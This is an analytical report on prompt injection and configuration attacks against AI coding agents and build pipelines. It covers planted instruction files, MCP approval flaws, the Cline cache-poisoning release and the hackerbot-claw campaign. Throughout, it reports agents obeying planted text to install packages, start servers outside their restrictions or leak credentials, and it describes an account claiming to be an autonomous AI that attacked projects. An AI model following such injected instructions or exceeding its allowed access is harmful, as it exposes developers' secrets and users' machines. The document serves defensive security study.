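The wording of the planted text mattered far more than what the developer typed. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, 15 to 19 still worked when the developer's request changed. But at most one worked when Liu and colleagues removed the heading that called the malicious task a mandatory first step. They think the editors may have built-in checks that ignore suspicious instructions. The assistant may also have skipped the task because it was unrelated to the developer's request.

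These numbers come from an easy case for the attacker, in which the developer had installed a file written to give the assistant orders and had switched off the permission prompts. Liu and colleagues argue that many developers do switch them off. They also tested an attack that doesn't need direct access to the terminal. They told the assistant to write the malicious commands into the project's own code, and it did so in 277 of 314 cases. A developer who later ran the program normally would run the commands too.

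### Tests on newer models

The models in that study are long out of date. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, argues that published attack success rates of 42–98% against agents that operate a computer come mostly from retired models, and from the weakest model in each comparison. Saban tried hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they carried out tasks in a web browser, and none of 140 multi-step attempts worked. But when the same models worked as coding agents, attacks planted in a "skill", a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban attributes the difference to developers training models hardest against attacks on web pages, where attackers have concentrated.

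*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a lower rate from a public competition, in which contestants' attacks succeeded in 2.51% of chats in coding scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if it passed every test that applied to it, which could include hiding the injection from the user, so the figure may leave out cases where the agent obeyed but revealed the injection. The rate is also per chat, and an attacker who can try many wordings against the same product before using one on a victim doesn't need most of them to work.

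*IterInject* (2026) tests a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites the planted text using feedback from failed attempts. Against Claude Code, the refined text fully succeeded on five of nine targets, compared with one for plain instructions. It succeeded on all three targets that leaked information, two of three that ran something temporary, and none of the three that required a lasting change to files. The last result is encouraging because CurXecute and the Copilot attack both depended on a lasting change, but three targets are weak evidence.

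The risk also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which tested agents on poisoned projects, attacks succeeded most often and produced the fewest warnings when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the developer's request hardly mattered, probably because their planted text was in a rule file. An assistant looks up the rule file whatever the task, but it may read an ordinary project file only when the task calls for it. In the *Beyond the Payload* tests, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, was fooled most often, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the hardest to fool.

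Individual demonstrations still report high attack success rates. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. Agents follow the README when they set up a new project, so an extra step in it looks like part of the setup. The 2026 results suggest that newer models are much better at ignoring orders in text they recognise as somebody else's, but they remain easy to mislead when the orders are in a file that is supposed to contain instructions.

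### Planted text outside the laboratory

Two pieces of 2026 research went beyond test machines. In one, the security company Tenet used Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from programs. The address a program sends its reports to is often public, so anyone who finds it can submit a false report. Tenet's reports contained a made-up section on fixing the problem, which told the agent to run a package. When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP, as Cursor had fetched the Slack message, and ran the package directly. According to TNW's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

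Hackread's *Agentjacking* adds that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry addresses by 17 June 2026, which means only that they could receive a false report. It also says that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test code. This is more worrying, because these agents were in use at real companies and an attacker could have put anything in the package.

An attacker can exploit an AI tool without writing a hostile instruction. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that an Israeli start-up examined 8,265 files in which large companies' websites give guidance to AI tools. Of these, 120 mentioned a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names, uploaded packages that reported back to them, and got their first response within an hour.

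Tenet and the start-up were researchers using harmless code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected hidden instructions that other people had planted on GitHub and replayed them offline on five current models. Four never carried out an instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model, obeyed in about one case in five, mostly when acting as an agent that sorts incoming issues. In one case it contacted an address chosen by the attacker and printed environment variables and the user's identity. Projects tend to choose small, fast models for sorting issues because the agent runs on every new one. Some of the resistance was rather crude, since Claude Sonnet returned no answer at all in 16 of 43 runs and Claude Opus returned none in 22.

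Criminals have planted files that make an editor start programs, including one that Google Cloud links to a known hacking group. In those cases the editor, rather than the AI model, runs the commands. A confirmed attack on a developer's own machine that depended on the model following planted instructions was harder to find until October 2026.

### An instruction file aimed at Codex

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported that it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, its report, traces the instruction to install it to a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Codex reads AGENTS.md when it starts and treats it as the project's instructions.

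The package, function-color, belonged to a criminal campaign that had gone unnoticed on npm for about two years. The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines, with the attack near the end. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that the length and dull tone help the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

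Like CurXecute, the file exploited an agent's ability to edit the list of programs it starts. It told Codex to add a fake tool server to its own settings, and starting that server installed the package outside the restrictions Codex normally places on commands. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the file also had Codex start a second session with a bypass flag. Because those settings apply to every project on the computer, the attacker's entry would have loaded again in every later Codex session.

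Forever ran the attacker's file on an isolated machine, and Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless program that opened a calculator in place of the package. The researchers installed the real package once. They then wrote a similar file asking Claude Code to send its traffic through what looked like a company gateway, which exposed the user's login token about half the time. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two rates are not a fair comparison because they used a different attack on each product.

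How the file got into the folder is unknown. Forever showed that a web page can save an AGENTS.md file to Downloads without a click, but has no evidence that this happened to the customer. The news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's test page and found, as David reports, that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed only a download notification, while Brave asked first. The developer must then start an agent in that folder. Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes one after the user has worked there.

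Forever, which has a product to sell, says that about half of its customers run coding agents in Downloads. That figure counts companies where this happens at all, not individual developers. David notes that function-color's campaign delivered Windows malware, yet the planted file used a macOS tool to launch the installation, so it is unclear what the package would have done to this customer.

The case is therefore good evidence that somebody has written an attack of this kind and that it reached a real machine, but not that it has succeeded against anyone. NVIDIA had demonstrated a similar idea in April, with a malicious software package that wrote an AGENTS.md file to redirect Codex, though there the attacker was already running code on the machine.

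Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This goes too far, because an agent could refuse to follow instructions from a folder that websites can write to, or ask a person before changing the list of programs it starts. Browsers could also ask before saving an instruction file, as Brave does.

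## Project files that an editor trusts and runs

An attacker who can change a project configuration file may not need a model to follow planted instructions, because ordinary program code reads the file and starts whatever it lists. The developer's main protection is that the editor or agent asks for approval before starting anything, but several tools in 2025 and 2026 asked at the wrong time or not at all.

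### MCPoison: approval tied to a name

CurXecute needed a fooled model to add an entry to Cursor's list of MCP servers. MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136) used an entry that the developer had already approved. Each entry has a name and a command, and Cursor starts the server by running the command. The first time Cursor found an entry in a project, it asked the developer to approve it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, reported for the security company Check Point that Cursor then remembered only the name. The attack took four steps:

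1. Someone with write access to a shared project adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a word.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the prompt and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name and changes its command.
4. When the colleague next fetches the project's changes or reopens Cursor, the new command runs without a prompt.

In the demonstration, the new command gave the researchers a command line on the victim's machine. Cursor ran the new command again each time the project opened, so an attacker would have regained access when the victim reopened the project after restarting the computer.

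An attacker with write access to a project can already add hostile source code, but that code does nothing until somebody builds or runs it, and colleagues often review it first. MCPoison ran as soon as the project opened. Its severity therefore depends on how hard write access is to get, and the official scorers disagreed about that. According to GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), GitHub scored the flaw 7.2 out of 10 because it treated write access as a high privilege, while NVD treated it as a low one and scored the flaw 8.8. NVD's view looks more realistic, because ordinary team members have write access, and within a month of the fix, the Nx malware had published GitHub tokens belonging to more than 1,700 users.

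Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the problem, so the researchers tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. Cursor now ties the approval to the entry's contents instead of its name.

This fixes the flaw that Check Point described, but an entry's command often just starts a script stored in the project or a package from npm. An attacker who rewrites the script leaves the entry unchanged, so a check on the entry alone would not detect the change. The fix also depends on the developer reading the new command, and if colleagues edit the file often, people will probably get used to approving the changes.

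Nobody has reported a real attack that used MCPoison. CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after the CVE came out, which is too early to mean much. On 8 November 2026, an automated statistical forecast on GCVE gave about a 32% chance that somebody would try to exploit the flaw within the next month, higher than for 98% of known flaws. Any attempt would work only on copies of Cursor more than a year out of date.

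### Amazon Q: programs started from a copied project

MCPoison required the victim to approve something, but Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a flaw in Amazon Q's VS Code extension that let MCP servers start without the developer's approval. Maor Dokhanian found it in April 2026. If a project contained an MCP file in Amazon Q's own folder, the extension read the file and started every server it listed as soon as the developer activated Amazon Q. The flaw is CVE-2026-12957, and The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity as 8.5.

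The new program also inherited the developer's environment variables, including any cloud credentials stored there, so the attacker did not have to search the disk for them. Wiz's test file looked up which AWS account the developer had logged in to and sent the result to an outside server. The result did not include the account's keys, but a program able to use the keys could have copied them too.

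Wiz and AWS disagree about whether the victim had to trust the workspace first. Wiz says no workspace trust check stopped the extension from starting programs in untrusted folders. AWS says the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted", and The Hacker News describes the same sequence. Wiz ran the attack and AWS knows its own code, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which account is right.

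The disagreement affects how severe the flaw is more than whether it is one. AWS classed the behaviour as a flaw even though, by its own account, the developer had agreed to trust the folder. It fixed the flaw by adding a separate prompt that shows the developer an unfamiliar MCP server before Amazon Q loads it. AWS evidently did not think that trusting a folder meant approving every program the folder might start.

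Amazon delivered the fix on 12 May 2026, about three weeks after Wiz's report, through an automatic update to the language server (the background program behind the extension). Wiz says version 1.65.0 is enough, but AWS recommends 1.69.0, which also fixes CVE-2026-12958. Because of that flaw, a symbolic link in a project (a file that points to another file elsewhere on the disk) could lead Amazon Q outside the folder the developer had trusted. The flaws also affected Amazon Q's plug-ins for JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio, which run the same language server.

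### Claude Code: commands that ran before the answer

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three related problems that Check Point found in Claude Code. All three involve a settings file that Claude Code reads from the project so that everyone on a team gets the same set-up.

The first involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as tidying a file after each edit. The researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code showed a dialog asking whether they trusted the folder, with a note that it might execute files "with your permission". They expected another prompt before anything ran, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 by rewriting the dialog to warn about such commands.

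The new dialog also mentioned MCP servers, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to start one without the developer's approval. They found two settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance. Both worked from the project's own settings file, so a copied project could approve its own servers. When the researchers tried this, the calculator appeared on top of the trust dialog before anyone had answered it. Check Point reported the flaw, CVE-2025-59536, on 3 September 2025, and within three weeks Anthropic had made Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before starting any server.

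The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let an attacker steal a developer's API key, the access token for Anthropic's service, without running a command. A project could change the web address to which Claude Code sends its requests, so an attacker could direct them to their own server. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the developer had answered the dialog. A stolen key could also expose colleagues' work, because people in the same Anthropic workspace share uploaded files. The service did not allow anyone to download those files directly, but the researchers asked Claude to make an identical copy of one and downloaded the copy. Anthropic took two months to fix the flaw, and Claude Code now sends nothing until the developer accepts the dialog.

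OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook* scores CVE-2025-59536 at 8.7 and, as of 5 November 2026, lists no known exploitation. But criminals use the general method, as the Miasma worm shows.

### Cursor's decision to leave workspace trust off

VS Code had the same problem before it had AI agents. Wiz's list of related flaws includes one in VS Code itself from 2020 and one in an npm extension from 2021. VS Code's answer is Workspace Trust, which opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode until the user chooses to trust it. A project file can set a task, such as starting a build, to run whenever the folder opens, but the editor doesn't run tasks in restricted mode.

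Cursor inherits this feature but ships with it switched off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed in September 2025 that a project with such a task ran its command as soon as someone opened the folder in Cursor, with no prompt. According to Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, somebody had raised the same issue on GitHub in November 2023, and the maintainer replied that users could turn the setting on. Instead of a task, Imperva's own demonstration used a setting that names a helper program for PHP files, so viewing one PHP file in the project ran the attacker's script.

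Cursor gave Oasis much the same reply and promised new guidance. In the October 2025 version of *Agent Security*, Cursor explained that restricted mode "breaks AI and other features" that people use the editor for, and recommended a basic text editor for untrusted projects. In September 2026, *Agent Security* still listed workspace trust as off by default and gave the same advice about the text editor.

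So Cursor has tightened its handling of MCP entries, but tasks remain a risk for anyone who has not changed the setting. Cursor leaves restricted mode off by default because that mode disables AI features, and without them users have little reason to choose Cursor. A restricted mode can be more selective. In December 2025 the editor Zed began opening new projects in a restricted mode that ignores the project's settings and does not start any language servers or MCP servers configured in them until the user reviews the project and trusts it.

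### Does opening a project mean trusting it?

The companies generally argue that a developer who opens or trusts a project accepts what comes with it. Anthropic made this argument most fully in its reply to *TrustFall*, a May 2026 article by Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems. *TrustFall* shows that once a developer had trusted a folder, Claude Code would still start the project's MCP servers on the project's own authority. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. In its view, CVE-2025-59536 was one because the command ran before the developer had answered, whereas a command that runs after the developer agrees is intended behaviour.

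There is a good case for letting the developer decide whether to trust a project. Developers who work on a project will usually install its dependencies and run its tests, and both can run any command the project's authors choose. A tool cannot reliably distinguish a hostile command from an unusual build step, and the developer has more information than the tool about where the project came from.

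Developers also open projects to find out whether to trust them. They look at a stranger's pull request, compare several small libraries before picking one, or download a coding test for a job interview. Wiz mentions fake interviews of this kind as a known North Korean tactic. An assistant that can explain unfamiliar code is especially useful at this stage, but developers who follow Cursor's advice to switch to a plain text editor have to do without it. Forever Security found that about half of its customers run coding agents in their Downloads folders, which suggests that people do not keep their agents away from files they have not checked.

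It also matters what the developer is told when the tool asks. Adversa compared four command-line agents, all of which started the project's MCP servers after one yes and had "trust" as the default answer:

| Agent | Does the trust prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

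Claude Code's dialog was better before version 2.1, when it warned that the project's MCP file could run code and let the developer trust the folder with MCP switched off. The later dialog asks whether the developer created or trusts the project, and explains that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", which a developer could reasonably take to mean the project folder. But an MCP server is an ordinary program with the developer's full permissions, so it can also read SSH keys and other projects.

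Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the line where it likes, and objects only that the developer's consent is uninformed. Anthropic's conduct in 2025 supports this objection. The hook in Check Point's first report also ran after the researchers had clicked yes, yet Anthropic published a security advisory and fixed the problem by making the warning clearer. It is hard to see why a vague dialog was a flaw in August 2025 but acceptable in 2026. Adversa also points out that when a project file asks Claude Code to switch off permission prompts, the developer gets a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default. Anthropic answers that the two settings act on different parts of the program and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence.

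Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 suggests some change. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for approval of the servers in a project's MCP file separately from asking whether to trust the folder, although some sessions skip the server prompt. Anthropic also states that Claude Code ignores a copied project's approval of its own servers while the folder is untrusted. That wording implies that the project's approvals still count after the developer trusts the folder, in which case accepting that one prompt would still be enough to run the servers.

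A developer's decision to trust a folder can also still apply after its files change. Claude Code saves that decision for each folder, and the project changes every time the developer fetches colleagues' work. Unless the tool asks again when the configuration changes, this is the weakness that MCPoison exploited, applied to a whole folder.

Companies responded differently to GhostApproval, a flaw that Wiz reported in their coding assistants. A project contains a symbolic link with a harmless name, so when the developer approves an edit to what looks like an ordinary file, the assistant changes a different one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our threat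 model", arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July 2026 that Claude Code had begun warning about such links on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived, so by that account Claude Code was already stricter than the reply suggests. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-48124*, versions of Cursor before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from a project's Claude settings file without separate approval. Cursor fixed this as a vulnerability, although by its own argument a user who opened the project in Cursor had already chosen to trust the project.

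### The archive that cost a company millions

A 2025 theft from a cryptocurrency organisation began when a developer opened a stranger's code in an AI-assisted editor. Google Cloud, which does not name the organisation, attributes the attack with "moderate confidence" to UNC4899, a group backed by the North Korean state.

The attackers proposed collaborating with a developer on an open-source project and persuaded them to download an archive to a personal device. The developer soon sent it to a work computer using AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. There the developer explored the archive in the AI-assisted editor and eventually ran Python code hidden in it. The code started a program disguised as the command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. That program gave the attackers access to the work computer.

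The attackers then moved into the company's cloud, probably using sessions in which the developer was already logged in. They changed the build pipeline's settings so that it wrote access tokens to its logs, and one of those tokens belonged to an account with broad permissions. With it, they reached a system that handled customer information and found a database password in an environment variable. They then reset the passwords and login codes of several valuable customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

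Google attributes very little of this to AI. It says the developer ran the code, using an editor with AI features. It does not name the editor, report that an assistant suggested or ran the command, or mention a project configuration file or a trust prompt. An agent might have run the code while exploring the archive, or a task might have started when the folder opened, but the developer could equally have pressed a run button. The same publication describes the Nx malware's use of a language model, so Google would probably have mentioned an AI agent here if its investigators had found that one ran the code.

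The case is better evidence about trust. The developer believed they were working with a genuine collaborator and moved the archive to a work machine on purpose, so they would very likely have said yes if asked whether they trusted the folder. If a project file started the program, a prompt naming the program before it ran might have helped, but the program was disguised as a familiar tool to get past that kind of check.

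Google advises restricting AirDrop and similar transfers on developers' machines, and watching for an editor that starts unexpected command-line tools or connects to newly registered web addresses. Those checks apply whether the developer, a settings file or an AI agent started the program.

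## AI agents working inside the build pipeline

An AI agent in a build pipeline has nobody to answer its permission prompts, whereas somebody is usually there when an agent runs on a developer's own machine. The pipeline's maintainers instead decide beforehand, in a workflow file, which event starts the agent, what it may do and which secrets its job can access. Often that event is a new issue, a bug report or request that anyone with a GitHub account can post, so a stranger can choose when the agent runs and write much of what it reads.

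Projects accept this because they receive more issues and pull requests than their maintainers can comfortably read. *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's article for the security company Aikido, lists the jobs they hand over, such as labelling new issues, summarising long threads, suggesting fixes and drafting release notes. Some projects go further. According to *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026), the .NET runtime project has an agent that investigates failed builds every twelve hours and files issues about them, and another that reads those issues and proposes repairs.

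Most projects do not yet run AI agents in their build pipelines. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) found a coding agent in the current workflows of 4,598 of about 197,000 active GitHub repositories searched in October 2026, or 2.3%. Among repositories less than a year old, 7.9% had used an agent this way at some point, compared with 2.6% of older ones. About 38% of the workflows with agents review code and 34% sort issues, while fewer than 6% write code.

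### PromptPwnd

An agent in a pipeline is most dangerous when it reads text from strangers, has access to secrets and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Pipeline agents often have all three abilities, because even a comment on a public issue can expose information to outsiders.

In early December 2025, Aikido reported finding this combination in GitHub and GitLab workflows. The workflows used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's AI Inference, a tool for sending a prompt to a model from a workflow. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies had the flaw but names only one affected project, Google's own Gemini CLI repository.

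Google's maintainers used Gemini to sort incoming issues, and the workflow put each issue's title and text in the prompt. The agent's job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. The agent could run only four commands, which printed text or viewed, edited and commented on issues, but these were enough to leak its credentials. Aikido wrote an issue that ended with a passage disguised as an additional instruction file, and the agent followed it and copied its credentials into the issue's text. Aikido did this in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

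The workflow avoided the flaw behind the Nx attack by passing the title as a variable, which the shell treats as data. This does not protect a model, which still processes the title's text.

A project's exposure depended heavily on each tool's defaults. The ready-made workflow steps for Claude Code and Codex run only for people with write access to the repository, unless the maintainers change a setting. Codex has another safeguard that maintainers would also have to weaken. Daelman calls changing the Claude Code setting extremely dangerous, because in Aikido's tests an outsider who could start such a workflow could almost always get a privileged GitHub token. This was true even when the workflow left the outsider's text out of the prompt and Claude looked it up itself.

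Aikido, which sells a scanner for these flaws, reported no victims. CyberScoop repeated Aikido's claim to have the first evidence that the problem affects real projects. The first damaging case followed within weeks.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that runs in VS Code and other editors and on the command line. On 21 December 2025, seventeen days after Aikido's article, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to analyse each new issue. They enabled the setting that lets any GitHub user start the agent and allowed it to run commands, edit files and browse the web.

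They did limit the job in other ways. According to Cline's post-mortem, the job's GitHub token could read but not change the code, and it could edit issues. The only secret the job could access directly was a key for Anthropic's service.

Adnan Khan, the researcher who had also pointed out the Nx title flaw, found that this was not enough. In *Clinejection*, he describes a test on a copy of the repository, using an issue title that looked like an error message and contained a request for Claude to install a helper package. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's own repository, but it led to a commit in an outsider's fork. Claude installed the package in every attempt, and its installation script ran immediately, before the model could inspect it.

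### How a minor job reached the release job

The route from there to Cline's users ran through a cache, a store of files that a pipeline keeps between runs to avoid downloading the same packages again. On GitHub, all jobs that run on a project's main branch can read from and add to the same cache, even if their workflow files never mention caching. Cline's issue-sorting job and nightly release job both ran on the main branch.

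No job can overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a project's cache passes 10 GB. Code running in the issue-sorting job could therefore fill the cache to push out the genuine packages, then store altered ones under the names the release job would look for. Until November 2025, GitHub made these deletions only once a day, and Khan says the attack was much harder then.

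At about 2 am UTC, the nightly job would load the altered packages and run them with access to Cline's publishing tokens. Those tokens were meant for test releases but could also publish ordinary ones, because Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline published its nightly and ordinary command-line versions as the same npm package. Cline required a maintainer's approval for ordinary releases, but someone with a stolen token could publish without it.

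Cline sensibly restricted the issue-sorting job's own token, and those restrictions would have contained the damage if the job had been isolated. But the job shared a store of runnable code with another job that had different permissions. To see the risk, the maintainers had to know that GitHub allows this sharing, which Khan says is often misunderstood.

### From the report to the unauthorised release

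Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email, then sent further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, one of them to Cline's chief executive. After receiving only a ticket number in reply, Khan published on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour.

By then somebody else had almost certainly used it. Michael Bargury, who had reconstructed the Amazon Q attack, also reconstructed the one on Cline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). At 03:51 UTC on 28 January, an account whose name imitated "github-actions" opened an issue with an injected instruction in its title, then closed it five minutes later. The account opened and closed more test issues until 31 January. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly release jobs from 31 January to 3 February, of the kind that Khan's own public cache-tampering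 tool causes.

The break-in had started twelve days before Khan's article appeared, so the article did not cause it. But Khan's testing may have helped the attacker. Khan ran the tests on a public copy of the repository, where the trial issues were visible from 2 January, and Bargury concludes that the attacker copied the technique from there. Cline could have fixed the flaw at any time in those weeks.

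On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for npm and Open VSX, and passed the claim on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing token and revoked the old ones, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. According to Cline's post-mortem, staff checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear on that page.

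At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line agent. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's advisory, describes the change as one added post-install script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that the user had not asked for. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 am and deprecated the bad one seven minutes later. The Hacker News (2026) cites StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads during those eight or so hours. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

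### Cline's account beside Khan's and Bargury's

Cline says no malicious code was delivered and its editor extensions were never affected. The program itself was identical to the previous release. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed. Cline rated the incident as low severity in its advisory.

Bargury objects to that rating and to the phrase "unauthorized publication". Cline accurately described what the release contained, but the rating, like the score for Amazon Q's broken payload, reflects a choice the attacker made and is a poor guide to what the attacker could have done. Anyone who could publish under Cline's name could have shipped a credential stealer to all of those machines. If the stolen tokens included those for the extension, as the anonymous email suggested, an automatic update could have reached far more people before 9 February,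 as Cline had celebrated five million installations.

Khan criticized Cline most harshly for its five weeks of silence. Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and conceded that Khan had been right to doubt the token replacement.

The attacker's identity is less certain. Bargury thinks it was a bug hunter staging a demonstration, because the payload was mild and the same account had attacked a test repository that New Relic, a software-monitoring company, had set up for researchers to probe. That fits the evidence, but demonstrations do not normally install software on thousands of strangers' computers. The evidence linking the January issue to the February release is circumstantial. Bargury could not recover the code that the planted title led to, and nobody has published a record of the token being taken from the release job.

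Cline has since removed caching from the workflows that hold release credentials and set up npm publishing with short-lived credentials. Permanently deleting the stored token would have prevented the 17 February release, but short-lived credentials alone would not have kept altered packages out of the nightly job.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Ten days after the Cline release, another attacker was moving quickly through the workflows of well-known projects. The GitHub account hackerbot-claw described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. In *hackerbot-claw*, written for StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) traced its activity from 21 February to 2 March. Robinson (2026) rated the campaign high severity in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory sent through the Open Source Security Foundation's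 mailing list.

Sharma lists seven targets, including Microsoft and Datadog projects. In almost every case, the bot tried to make the pipeline download and run the same script, changing only its method of attack. It altered build scripts that a workflow ran from strangers' pull requests, and hid commands in branch names and file names that workflows pasted into a shell.

Sharma's article gives the number of successes as four, five and six in different places, apparently because two of the cases are unclear. The bot's code ran in awesome-go (a list of Go software), Akri (a cloud project) and Trivy, and at Datadog, which has confirmed it. It probably ran at Microsoft too, since one step took over two and a half minutes instead of milliseconds. At RustPython, a command in the branch name started but failed on an encoding error.

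Trivy was the worst affected project. The bot used a `pull_request_target` workflow to steal a long-lived access token, and nineteen minutes later someone used it to push a change to the repository. The intruder then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension that contained prompts for local AI tools.

All of these break-ins relied on ordinary workflow flaws. The bot also tried and failed to manipulate AI agents. In the ambient-code project, a workflow had Claude review pull requests from anyone. The bot replaced the project's instruction file for Claude with orders to commit a change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the manipulation, refused and warned the maintainers, and did so again when the bot tried a subtler version. Sharma credits the model as the only defence that held in the campaign.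 But according to the same article, the workflow let Claude run only a few commands for reading and commenting, so it could not have made the commit even if it had obeyed.

Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, writing from Datadog's side in *When an AI agent came knocking*, counted 16 pull requests and two issues from the account across nine repositories. The two issues were attempts to get Datadog's issue-sorting agent to relabel every open issue and edit a file that assigns reviewers, but Claude ignored both. In another Datadog repository, a command hidden in a file name ran, and the bot pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog's rules for the main branch and release tags stopped it from going further. Including the two attempts at ambient-code, at least four of the account's 18 submissions were prompt injections, none of which worked.

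The evidence that an AI agent ran the campaign is mostly the account's own description, though the campaign's speed and variety are consistent with that. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* links the campaign to a throwaway account that had tried the same technique a month earlier on a New Relic test repository. The Cline attacker also practised on a New Relic test repository, but Bargury saw three separate accounts at work there and took them for bug hunters, so the overlap does not show that one person was behind both attacks.

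### Instruction files and newer models

At Cline, Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions in a planted title to install a helper package. Weeks later at ambient-code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a bot's instructions to post a false approval. The difference is due partly to the model and partly to the request, since installing a helper package looks more like routine work than posting a false approval does.

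*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) tested this on real pipelines, running eleven attacks five times each in temporary repositories with workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Every provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Instructions in the text of an issue or pull request failed completely against six of the nine models. The two attacks that added an instruction file to the pull request succeeded against every model except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The agent's program loads such a file before the review starts and treats it as guidance from the project's owners, although here it came from the person who submitted the pull request.

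In one test, the pull request contained a security check with a subtle weakness and an instruction file saying that another team reviewed such code. Claude did not report the weakness, though it did when the file was absent. This attack does not need a secret or a command, so the read-only token that GitHub gives to a stranger's pull request does not prevent it. Other attacks tested did steal a token, because GitHub's standard step for fetching code saves the job's token in a file on the build machine, much as CodeBuild had kept one in memory.

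The researchers ran each attack only five times, and they note that an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. Attackers can also keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting a prompt injection past Opus 4.6, compared with 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5.

### How common the weaknesses are

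Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations have at least one GitHub workflow open to script injection or with a dangerous trigger such as `pull_request_target`. These flaws, which don't depend on AI, enabled the Nx attack and most of hackerbot-claw's successes. An organisation with thousands of workflows counts as vulnerable even if only one of them is, so the share of vulnerable workflows must be much lower.

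The best figures for workflows that use AI come from *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), by Wang, Hou and colleagues. They scanned 13,392 such workflows in 10,792 repositories, checked each alert by hand, and judged 496 workflows (3.7%) exploitable by an outsider. These were in about 4% of the repositories. The team based its judgments on the workflow files, without attacking the projects. It notified projects including OpenAI's Codex, which acknowledged the flaw in its issue labeller.

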